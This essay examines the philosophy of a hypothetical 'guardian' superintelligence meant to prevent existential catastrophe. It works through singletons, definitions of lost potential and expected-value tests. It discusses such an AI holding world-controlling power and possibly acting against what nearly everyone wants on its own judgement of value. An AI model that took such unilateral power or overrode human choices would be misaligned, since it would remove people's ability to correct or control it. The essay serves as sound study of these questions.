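# Why an AI told to prevent the loss of humanity's potential needs a theory of value

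## An AI whose only job is to prevent catastrophe

A guardian AI is a hypothetical machine, far more capable than any person or government, whose only assigned task is to prevent catastrophes. For example, it would stop someone from assembling a virus that could kill most of humanity, or two countries from moving towards nuclear war. It would leave everything else to people, including tax rates, religion and the settlement of other planets. Its mandate is the statement of what it must prevent and what it may do in the process. Much of the idea's appeal is that this mandate looks short.

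Versions of the proposal include AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" and the peacekeeping superintelligence that Neyman (2025) sketched in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. A guardian is useful only if engineers have first solved the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Even if they have, which is a very large assumption, the makers still have to decide which goals to intend, and engineering can't decide that for them. Preventing disasters is about the most modest goal they could choose.

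### Why anyone would want a guardian

Some technologies could cause a catastrophe if even one person misused them. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In Bostrom's main example, an atomic bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Keeping the method secret would fail because physicists elsewhere would discover it too, and glass is too common for a ban to work. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would sooner or later start destroying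 cities, and governments would respond with informers, raids and summary executions.

Bostrom generalizes this into the hypothesis that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would wreck civilization even at great cost to themselves. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The story about glass and batteries shows how little would stop a black ball, though it does not prove that one exists.

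AI makes the worry more specific. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to launch attacks. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not humans lose control of it. If Nielsen is right, a world of perfectly obedient AIs would still be dangerous, because some of the people they obey would be dangerous. A guardian AI would detect and stop threats that states cannot.

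Governments might manage without a guardian. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a plan for an international deal among the major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Anybody who expects such a deal to hold has less need of a guardian. But it would have to hold in Bostrom's semi-anarchic world, where each party may gain by cheating while the others comply, and none can be sure the others are complying. Countries in an arms race usually know that it is costly even if no war follows, and they race anyway. A guardian is attractive here because it could enforce the terms itself.

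The remaining motive for limiting the AI to preventing catastrophe is uncertainty about values. A machine powerful enough to police the world could also be told to make the future as good as possible, but people disagree about what "good" means and show no sign of agreeing before such a machine is built. A devout Muslim and a secular hedonist would write different instructions, and each would have reason to dread the other's. Everyone might also be wrong. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill observes that philosophers' utopias quickly come to look dystopian, because nobody yet knows what an ideal future is like. He would rather aim for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards something good.

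A guardian suits that outlook well because it would keep people alive and leave them to go on arguing. It might also be easier to agree on, since a government that would go to war to stop an AI built around its rival's ideals might tolerate one that only prevents plagues and wars. But the guardian loses much of both advantages over the more ambitious machine if its mandate includes a disputed picture of the good future.

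### Singletons and sovereigns

Two of Bostrom's terms help describe what a guardian would be. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

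A guardian needs the first of those powers because otherwise a rival AI of equal strength could disable it, or shield the people it was trying to stop. A guardian with the first power would more or less have the second too. A machine that can turn back any army could also redraw any border, and only its mandate would keep it from doing so. So a world with an effective guardian is a singleton, or very close to one.

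Living under such an AI need not feel like tyranny, even though the idea sounds tyrannical. In Bostrom's description, a superintelligent singleton might be "virtually undetectable" in everyday life, subtly enforcing certain background conditions, such as security, while an enormous variety of people and groups pursue their own ends. A guardian like this is attractive because someone could vote, trade, marry and quarrel for eighty years without ever running into it.

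The same note also describes the drawback of a singleton. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states may overtake it, intervene, take in the people who flee, or serve as an example to its reformers. A bad singleton has no neighbours to do any of this, and Bostrom adds that good surveillance and security technology might make it perpetually stable. A good singleton could reduce this risk by keeping a diversity of societies within itself, but that safeguard depends on it being good already. People might not live to correct a mistake in the mandate, which is why a few words in it deserve so much attention.

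The other term, "sovereign", describes the kind of job a machine has, whereas "singleton" describes who is in charge. "Sovereign" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he sorts possible superintelligent machines by how they work. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range objectives. Its makers might, for instance, tell it to bring about whatever is fairest and morally right, without knowing what that will turn out to be. In *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the chapter, Katja Grace notes that each of these machines could more or less imitate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do. Grace also notes that an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would still count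 as a sovereign.

A guardian and a world-ruling sovereign may have the same intelligence, the same sensors and the same ability to disarm a country. Both act on their own initiative, since a guardian that waited for a command might act too late to stop a plague. They differ only in what their makers told them to achieve. The guardian is told to stop certain things from happening, while the sovereign is told to make the world go well. If the guardian's instruction turns out to be as broad as the sovereign's, no other difference separates them.

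### Describing and evaluating

How broad an instruction is depends on what a machine would have to know or decide to follow it. Philosophers call a term descriptive if a person can apply it without judging anything good or bad, and evaluative if applying it takes such a judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "red" and "water" as descriptive terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives examples including "wombat", "beer" and "unequal in income". The standard evaluative terms are "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong". Two people who disagree about everything in ethics can still agree that an animal is a wombat. People feel strongly about income inequality, but a statistician can establish that incomes in a country are unequal without having any view on whether that is bad.

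A hospital alarm can detect that a patient's heart has stopped, but not that the patient's life has been wasted. To detect a stopped heart, it doesn't need a view about whether the patient ought to live, and it sounds the same for a murderer as for a saint. Its designers made a value judgement when they decided that stopped hearts were worth detecting, but they made it once, in advance, and the alarm can work without making any of its own.

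There is no alarm for the second sentence. Suppose the patient spent forty years in a monastery copying manuscripts that no one ever read, and two visitors have a complete record of those years. One believes the copying was a form of prayer and calls the life well spent. The other thinks life is for enjoyment and calls it a waste. They agree on everything in the record but disagree about what a good life is, so better instruments would not bring them closer to agreement.

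This reflects Hume's Law, the principle that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". Trivial cases aside, a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs at least one evaluative premise. If that is right, a machine that knew all of physics, history and psychology could not reach a verdict on the monk from those facts alone. Someone would have to supply the missing premise, or the machine would have to settle on one itself.

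The distinction between describing and evaluating is not always clear, because words like "cruel", "selfish" and "courageous" seem to do both. To call Jane courageous is to describe her as willing to face risk and also to praise her. Philosophers call such terms thick, and some have used them against Hume's Law. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must grant that it is rude, and "rude" is a condemnation. The usual reply applies the same inference to "lewd", a word that carries values many people reject. From "this is an overt sexual display" it would follow that the display is lewd, and so in some way bad. Yet plenty of people accept that it is an overt sexual display and deny that it is bad, without seeming to contradict themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether this reply defeats Foot's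 argument.

John McDowell's argument about thick terms matters more in practice. He held that outsiders who could not enter into a community's moral outlook, even in imagination, could not work out which new cases the community's word for a virtue would cover. If so, no checklist of neutral facts could reliably replace the word. Many philosophers find this persuasive, though it remains in dispute. Either way, even if the line between description and evaluation is blurred, some cases are clear: "stopped heart" is a description, while "wasted life" is an evaluation. Thick terms in a mandate need particular attention because they can be mistaken for plain descriptions.

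The visitors at the bedside are relying on part of a theory of value, whether or not they could write it down. A theory of value is an account of what makes one thing better than another or, for a guardian's purposes, one future better than another. Philosophers also call it an axiology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes as mainly concerned with what things are good and how good they are. It starts from ordinary claims, such as that a knife is good, that lettuce is better for you than biscuits, or that it is good that you came. Some things are good only for what they lead to. Money, for example, can buy a house near a good school, which provides an education, which is good for something further. The traditional argument is that this chain must end in something good in itself, such as pleasure or knowledge. A theory of value has to identify what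 is good in itself.

The theory also needs a way to weigh amounts of different goods against each other. The question "Is pleasure better than knowledge?" has no clear meaning until someone specifies an amount of each, and comparing whole futures would mean weighing very large amounts of very different things. Some philosophers doubt that this task makes sense. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone, which leaves it unclear how one whole future could be better than another except by being better for those who live in it.

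Ranking futures also doesn't commit anyone to bringing about the best one. Consequentialism, the view that one should always do whatever would turn out best, is a further doctrine. A person can think one future is better than another and still deny that anyone has the right to impose it. Likewise, a guardian might need a theory of value just to recognise what it must prevent, without being told to bring about the best future it can find.

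A guardian AI could detect some catastrophes with almost no judgment about what is valuable. For most of its length, Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" sets the threshold for the devastation of civilization at an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Deciding whether another kind of disaster is "at least as bad" takes a little judgment, but a statistical office can measure deaths and output. The same passage mentions a graver category, existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction and also "the permanent blighting of our future potential for realizing value". The guardian's makers would naturally want protection from that too, since a guardian that kept everyone alive under a permanent tyranny would have missed something important. So they add an instruction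 to prevent the loss of humanity's potential. The question is whether the guardian could follow it by measuring events such as deaths, or would have to judge what makes a future worth having.

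## What counts as losing humanity's potential

Philosophers have defined existential catastrophe in several ways, and the AI's job would depend heavily on which definition its makers gave it. Under the narrowest definition, it would prevent only human extinction.

### Extinction

Even extinction needs a careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so an AI told to prevent extinction would have an impossible task. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) therefore specifies premature extinction. She also argues against tying the definition to our species or our planet. If our descendants evolved until biologists no longer classed them as human, or if they all moved to Mars and lived well there, that need not be a catastrophe. The best definition she finds is "the premature extinction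 of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where "sentient" means able to feel. In this literature, "humanity" is usually shorthand for something like that.

An AI told only to prevent human extinction would stop a plague that was going to kill everybody, but it would have no reason to stop a nuclear war that left a few million survivors. That holds even if the survivors' descendants were going to live by subsistence farming for the next million years and never rebuild an advanced civilization. Greaves lists this case along with two others that a definition based on extinction misses. In one, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people from then on live badly. In the other, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come any sooner.

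*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that rebellion is impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the sky with ash, farming fails for decades and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage happened when the regime took over, because after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone. An AI told to prevent extinction might deal with the volcano and leave the regime in place.

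### Bostrom's four classes

The broader concept comes from Bostrom (2002). *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Both adverbs rule out many disasters. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrific, but Bostrom does not count it, because humanity could eventually recover. He also excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

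The definition that most people now cite comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). It covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom uses the idea of technological maturity to divide these catastrophes into four classes. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Such a civilization could presumably send self-replicating probes to settle other star systems, redesign its own biology and build conscious machines.

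His first class of existential catastrophe is human extinction before technological maturity. A civilization that reached maturity, realized a reasonably large part of its potential and then died as the universe ran out of usable energy would count as an existential success.

The second class is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, perhaps because some resource it needed for rebuilding had run out. It might collapse and recover repeatedly. Or it might plateau somewhat above today's level, for instance because a stable world government blocked new technology and used surveillance and psychoactive drugs to make its overthrow impossible.

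A peaceful world of comfortable towns that gave up new technology for good would count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone there were happy. This makes more sense given the numbers Bostrom has in mind. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would live 10<sup>18</sup> years in total. His lower estimate for the part of the universe that humanity could reach is 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life, ten quadrillion times as many. Someone who thinks that good lives add up, wherever and whenever people live them, will consider the comfortable towns an almost total loss, while someone who doesn't may find nothing wrong with them.

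The third class, flawed realization, covers civilizations that reach maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later, and "dismally" means that the civilization can achieve only a small part of the value it could otherwise have had. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without conscious experience replace people and build an enormously rich and capable civilization, but arguably nobody is there to enjoy it. In another, there are vast numbers of very happy minds, but some other crucial ingredient of the best futures is missing. He also includes civilizations that start well but are bound to decay, such as one that splits into factions that use up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

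The last class is subsequent ruination, in which a mature civilization has good prospects and then loses them, most likely because of hostile aliens or another intelligent adversary from outside. Bostrom includes it for completeness, since people today can do little about it, but an AI guardian built to last might still be operating when it happened.

The last two classes, unlike the first two, are defined in evaluative terms, which, as Bostrom points out, makes the whole concept partly evaluative. His 2002 paper, which sorted roughly the same cases into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", shows how much can depend on the word "desirable". If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to a flourishing advanced civilization eighty years from now would be an existential catastrophe, unless medicine or some form of preservation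 kept today's people alive until then. Bostrom did not try to settle whether "desirable" should mean that.

### Ord's definition

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". We could end up with a world without humans, a world without civilization, or one whose civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Greaves considers Ord's definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. It doesn't need to mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

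Ord is more explicit than Bostrom about some awkward cases, and Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects the relevant passages from his book. For Ord, a permanent collapse counts as destroying humanity's potential even if there is "some remote chance of recovery", as long as very little of the potential remains. The destruction can also be gradual. If climate change passed a point of no return this century and ruined the world much later, the catastrophe would have happened this century.

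Humanity could lose its potential without anything getting worse. If our potential greatly exceeds what we have now, locking in the present state of the world would also be a catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child may be content at six, and the harm becomes obvious only when they are thirty and can't read.

People might also choose the catastrophe. Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia" include a world that commits itself forever to a single fundamentalist religion, and one whose people replace themselves with machines without realizing that the machines feel nothing. An AI following this definition might therefore have to act against something that almost everyone wanted, when nobody was ill or hungry, and it would need to be very sure of its judgement to do so.

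These broad definitions are now common in work on AI risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Ord's definition to identify the most severe kind of loss of control over AI, in which the harm is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "existential AI risk" to cover any outcome of AI that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's future potential. It separates extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, which need not begin with a disaster. When this happens, people lose any meaningful influence over events and the means of regaining it.

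Bostrom's and Ord's definitions both depend on the word "potential", and neither explains exactly what it means. Ord says he deliberately did not define how the set of possible futures determines our potential. That was probably sensible in a book meant to persuade people to take these dangers seriously, since readers with different ideals can all agree that losing our potential would be terrible. Leaving the term undefined would be less sensible in a mandate, because the guardian would have to decide what the word means.

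### From potential to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a case that Bostrom's definition does not settle, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the kind of outcome people have reason to avoid. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss was not permanent. They say the trouble is that potential comes in degrees, whereas the definition treats it as something humanity either has or has lost for good.

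Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. To calculate the expected value of the future, one takes each way the future might go, multiplies its value by its probability and adds up the results. A coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of £5. They use "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world".

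Under this definition, the regime's takeover is a catastrophe because it makes good futures very unlikely, and it remains one even if humanity later escapes by luck. That escape would be called an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which expected value is much higher than before. The origin of life was probably one.

A simpler definition would count the value that humanity actually loses. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable option, but it has an odd result. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes when the stranger gets home, and so perhaps which children are later born. If that led by some untraceable route to a permanent dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe. Also, nobody could be certain at the time that a takeover was a catastrophe, because a regime that looked permanent might still fall.

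Expected value avoids both problems, but it requires a choice of probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers the probabilities that a given observer's evidence supports, so two observers with different evidence can disagree about whether an event is a catastrophe. Under this definition, if the guardian is the observer, it might correctly call something a catastrophe based on evidence that no human has seen.

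### Three readings of "potential"

Someone who would rather keep the word "potential" has to say what it refers to. Greaves considers three possible readings.

The first defines humanity's potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. This is close to what people mean when they say that a lazy student has potential, since being unlikely to study doesn't reduce the student's potential. But Greaves thinks this definition fails to identify catastrophes, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble every human being, so the best possible future would be as good as before.

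Weighting each possible future by its probability is more natural than counting only the realistic ones. A realistic possibility is presumably one that is probable enough, and if probabilities matter, it is hard to see why they should matter only at a cut-off. A cut-off could mean that a future with a 2 per cent chance counts in full while one with a 0.5 per cent chance counts for nothing. Weighting by probability gives the second reading, on which potential is expected value.

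The third, more hopeful reading identifies potential with the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects it because many of the catastrophes people worry about would be catastrophes precisely because humanity did not act well. Suppose a dictator could restore free elections tomorrow but never will. If "humanity" includes the dictator, humanity acting as well as it can means that the dictator steps down, so on this reading the takeover has destroyed almost no potential. The objection has less force if machines enforce the regime and would keep doing so even if the dictator repented, because good behaviour would then no longer help. But the definition is not much use if it works only for that kind of dictatorship.

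The remaining option is to define the loss in terms of expected value. Greaves concludes that definitions in terms of potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions in terms of expected value, and that it would be less confusing to drop the word "potential" from the official definition. She does not claim that the argument is conclusive.

### The dictatorship with an escape hatch

To turn expected value into a test, one also has to say how large a loss is large enough. Greaves measures the loss against extinction. In plain notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

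E(now) − E(after C) > α × [E(now) − E(after X)]

Here E is the expected value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a fraction less than one. The left side is the expected value that the event removes, and the bracket on the right is what extinction would remove. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

She measures the effect of the event, not the effect of learning about it. Otherwise, people who discovered that their dictatorship could never fall would be suffering a second catastrophe, when they had only learned of the first. So "after C" means what the future would be worth if C happened, which can differ from what it would seem to be worth to someone who had just learned of C.

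Greaves's "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" is a more precise version of the regime with a slight chance of escape. A totalitarian government takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that somebody will overthrow it. Greaves gives no values for the outcomes, but suppose the future is worth 100 without the dictatorship and 0 if humanity goes extinct, and that a successful revolt would restore the full 100.

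Now suppose that a future under the dictatorship is worth 5. After the takeover, there is a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 5 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth 100, so the expected value is 4.95 + 1, or 5.95. The takeover has removed 94.05 of the original 100. That is more than 90, so it is an existential catastrophe with alpha at 0.9, and also at 0.5.

Life under the dictatorship might have a higher value under another theory. Perhaps the regime feeds everyone, leaves families alone and supports music, and the theory gives these things a lot of weight and political freedom rather little. If the same future is worth 40 under this theory, the expected value after the takeover is 39.6 + 1, or 40.6, and the loss is 59.4. The takeover is then a catastrophe if alpha is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

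The regime is the same under both theories, with the same secret police and the same 1 per cent chance of a revolt. The takeover is a catastrophe if life under the regime is worth less than about 9.1 with alpha at 0.9, or less than about 49.5 with alpha at 0.5. The best possible future is worth 100 throughout, because a revolt is always possible, so a guardian that used the first reading of "potential" would conclude that nothing had been lost.

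The number of existential catastrophes also depends on how good life under the regime is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two in their example if the regime takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, because the second event destroys most of the value that was left. On the same numbers, that is true if life under the regime is worth nothing, because the expected value falls from 100 to 1 and then from 1 to 0. But if life there is worth 5, the second event only lowers the expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of about 16 per cent of what remained.

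The test can also miss losses that the first reading would catch. Greaves notes that when a bad outcome is already close to certain, little expected value is lost if it happens. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that humanity will settle on a plateau worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance that it will reach a future worth 100. The expected value is 14.5. An event that made the plateau certain would reduce this to 10, a loss of 31 per cent, which is too small to count even with alpha at 0.5. But the value of the best possible future would fall from 100 to 10. Someone who thinks of humanity as a gifted child would probably call that a tragedy, even if it had always been likely.

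Finally, Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in torment and die without children, after which life returns to normal. If there were enough of them, this could remove as much expected value as extinction. Greaves excludes such cases because she considers them unrealistic, and the catastrophes people actually worry about would blight the whole future. The makers of a guardian might want to include this case, since a mandate that copied her definition would not require the guardian to stop the sadist.

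### Where to set alpha

Using extinction as the benchmark assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. The test fails for someone who thinks the future is worse than nothing on balance, for example because of what people do to animals. Suppose the expected value of the future is −10 and that of extinction is 0. If alpha is 0.9, the right side of the formula is −9. An event that changes nothing removes 0, which is more than −9, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says that people with such views would need a different benchmark, but leaves open what it should be.

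For people who think extinction would be terrible, the exact value of alpha matters little if nearly all the likely futures are either close to worthless or close to ideal, because then hardly any events fall between one threshold and another. That would support a contributor to *How would you define existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, who doubts that estimates of the risk would change much if the threshold moved from 75 per cent of potential lost to 99 per cent. The contributor thinks it matters more what "potential" means. But *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that futures probably don't divide neatly into those two groups. A permanent dictator might make the world almost as good as it could be, almost as bad, or anything in between, depending on what the dictator happened to want.

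The same paper asks why only drastic losses should matter. One of its examples is a strong world government that reduced cultural diversity and controlled its citizens more tightly, making every future period 5 per cent less valuable than it would otherwise have been. This would not count as an existential catastrophe with alpha at 0.5 or 0.9. Yet a permanent loss of 5 per cent reduces expected value as much as a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, and most people would want a guardian to act on a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

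*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that people who care about the long-term future should also work on "grand challenges", in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Its examples include the rights of digital minds and how space is governed. If the guardian's makers adopted this threshold and set alpha at 0.001, the guardian's task would include overseeing the settlement of other planets.

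## The argument, premise by premise

A guardian with a broad mandate must prevent any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The argument that it needs a theory of value to do this has four premises:

1. To prevent losses of potential, the guardian must sort events into those that are such losses and those that are not.
2. Except in the case of extinction, whether an event is such a loss depends on how good the resulting futures are.
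3. No value-free description sorts events in the same way.
4. The guardian will meet new kinds of event and must sort them itself.

The conclusion is that the guardian needs a working standard of value, meaning anything it can use to judge how good a future is. The standard could be a written theory or a pattern learned from thousands of labelled examples.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the closest published version of this argument in *Democratising Risk*, but theirs is about researchers. They criticize how most people in their field define existential risk, and they object to Ord's proposal that humanity should first bring existential risk down to a low level and then take its time working out what its potential is. They argue that nobody could tell whether the first stage was finished, because which risks count depends on what the potential is: "We must define what is morally valuable to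 identify what is dystopian." Somebody can publish a reply to a researcher who gets this wrong, but a guardian would act on its mistake.

### Sorting events before they happen

The premise that the guardian must sort events is hard to deny, because a machine that intervenes in some events and leaves others alone is already sorting them. The harder part is sorting them early. Bostrom points out that we usually handle disasters by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and then trying to prevent a repeat, which doesn't work when there is no chance to learn from failure. So the guardian has to judge an event by the futures it will probably lead to, even though the event may look harmless at the time.

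Suppose the world's governments adopt a constitution that nobody can ever amend, because machines enforce it. One version bans slavery, and another makes a single religion compulsory. Both rule out a huge number of possible societies. Hardly anyone would call the permanent end of slavery a loss of humanity's potential, but many people would say that about the compulsory religion. They would be thinking about what life is like in the societies that each version allows and forbids. Cases like this are the main reason to believe that whether a permanent restriction counts as a loss of potential depends on how good the futures are.

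### Clear cases and unclear ones

Bostrom accepts much of this. He calls existential risk "in part an evaluative notion" because value judgements define two of his four classes of it, flawed realization and subsequent ruination.

He qualifies this in a footnote, where he compares the concept to "democracy" and "efficient labor market". We can tell that a black hole is not a democracy without making a normative judgement. Other things are harder to classify without taking a stand on some normative issue, at least implicitly. For example, a country might hold honest elections but deny the vote to a third of its adult residents because they were born abroad. Whether it is a democracy depends partly on who ought to have a vote.

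If existential catastrophe is like this, the guardian's work is much easier. Nearly everything that happens on an ordinary day is like the jar of pebbles. A guardian could ignore a football match or a bank failure without any theory of value, because neither would permanently destroy humanity's potential on any sensible account.

But both of Bostrom's examples in the footnote are clear cases of things that are *not* democracies, and the guardian also has to recognise catastrophes when they come. His clear case of a flawed realization is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities that nobody uses. He expects general agreement that this would be an existential catastrophe if nobody reversed it, and he is surely right, because people would all judge that life to be bad. A machine that could not make or borrow that judgement would detect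 the small population, the damaged ecosystem and the unused technology, but it would have no reason to do anything about them.

The guardian also can't set unclear cases aside, whereas a political scientist who isn't sure whether a country is a democracy can call it a hybrid regime. If a government is about to make one religion compulsory for ever, a guardian that does nothing has in effect treated this as acceptable. Its makers could spare it many judgements by telling it to act only in clear cases, but they would then have decided themselves that the unclear losses were worth risking.

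So the sorting depends on value for some events other than extinction, including some of the most important, but not for all of them. Permanent stagnation seems to be an exception. To apply Bostrom's criterion, the guardian would only have to forecast whether humanity would ever reach technological maturity, which it could do without judging which futures are good. Perhaps the guardian's makers could also describe every other kind of loss without referring to value.

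### Replacing the evaluative words

Greaves considers whether anyone could define existential catastrophe without evaluative concepts. Definitions in terms of premature extinction avoid them, but she knows of no published definition of the broader concept that does. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a descriptive definition might have advantages. One could be that it is easier to use in scientific settings that discourage talk of good and bad. Greaves isn't convinced, because scientists could study particular events, such as a dictatorship locked in by AI, and leave the general concept evaluative.

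She also doubts that a descriptive definition would help people who disagree about values. They would agree about which events were existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events were, whereas with an evaluative definition they would agree that existential catastrophes were terrible but disagree about which events qualified. Neither definition seems clearly better to her for discussion. A descriptive definition is clearly attractive for a guardian, though, because people with very different values could all predict what the machine would do.

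According to Greaves, someone might get such a definition by starting with the evaluative one and replacing or supplementing its evaluative language with descriptions of the cases they think matter most. This relies on their beliefs about what is good and how the world works, so someone with other beliefs may think the new definition matches the old one poorly. The new definition is also usually narrower. That can help a researcher focus on the important cases, but a guardian would not prevent anything its makers left out of the definition.

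Suppose the guardian's makers wrote this rule: "Prevent any single organization from controlling more than 90 per cent of the world's armed force for over a century." The guardian could apply it by counting weapons and years. The makers would have chosen the rule because they thought permanent tyranny was terrible, but it doesn't fit tyranny very well. It would forbid a mild and popular world federation. It would allow a tyranny run jointly by three allied states, each with a third of the weapons. Depending on what counts as an organization, it might also forbid the guardian itself. The makers could correct these mistakes one by one, but to recognise them they would need to judge which outcomes were bad, and the rule was supposed to replace that judgement.

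A list of bad outcomes would last longer than a list of dangerous inventions, but it would still be incomplete. Designers in 1900 who listed inventions would have missed the hydrogen bomb, while "the death of most people" would have covered it. But they would hardly have thought to list Bostrom's rich civilization of machines without conscious experience. People in 2150 would presumably find other outcomes just as obviously bad that nobody today would think to include.

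Some philosophers would say that no list could be complete. McDowell's argument about thick terms, such as "cruel", is often read as supporting a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Shapelessness. On this view, the things an evaluative term covers have nothing in common that anyone could identify in non-evaluative terms, even with all the facts. People can be cruel by hitting, laughing, telling the truth or saying nothing, and it is hard to say what unites these without relying on an understanding of cruelty. If "dismal future" is also shapeless, a descriptive list could match it only by luck.

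Shapelessness is disputed, however, and the argument about guardians doesn't need it. The encyclopedia entry points out that a descriptive equivalent might exist even if nobody could learn it from the meaning of the word, just as people had to discover that water is H₂O. Suppose the hedonists are right that only pleasure and pain matter, and that they add up across lives. Then "reduces the total of pleasure minus pain by more than 90 per cent" might sort events exactly as the broad mandate should. A machine could in principle apply this test by scanning brains and making forecasts, with no evaluative words in its instructions.

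So the premise that no value-free description would do may be false. But only someone who already accepted hedonism would have a reason to choose the hedonist's description. A much more plausible premise is that nobody can *find* the right description without relying on a theory of value. With that premise, the argument shows that somebody needs a theory of value, but it might be the designers rather than the guardian.

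Another way to avoid evaluative words is to forbid too much. *Value-laden*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses an AI that has to find a cure for cancer with no important side effects. A 5 per cent rise in a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone would probably not matter, but people would think a 5 per cent rise in serotonin mattered a lot if it changed the patient's mood. The AI could know all of human biology without knowing which of these effects was "important". The entry therefore suggests telling it to minimize all side effects and to check any that remain with its human operator. "Any side effect" includes everything people care about, plus a lot they don't, but it is much simpler to specify than "important side effect".

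The equivalent for a guardian would be to prevent every large and permanent change. That would rule out the compulsory religion, and probably every other loss of potential that comes from a change, but also the constitutional ban on slavery, the eradication of a disease and the first self-sufficient town on Mars. A drug-designing AI can be this cautious because it limits only its own effects. A guardian would limit everyone's, and a world in which no large change could last would probably stagnate permanently.

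### Stagnation and extinction

Although Bostrom can describe permanent stagnation without evaluative words, his main reason for counting it as a catastrophe is the number of good lives it would prevent. That reason is much weaker for someone who doesn't think that the values of different lives can be added together.

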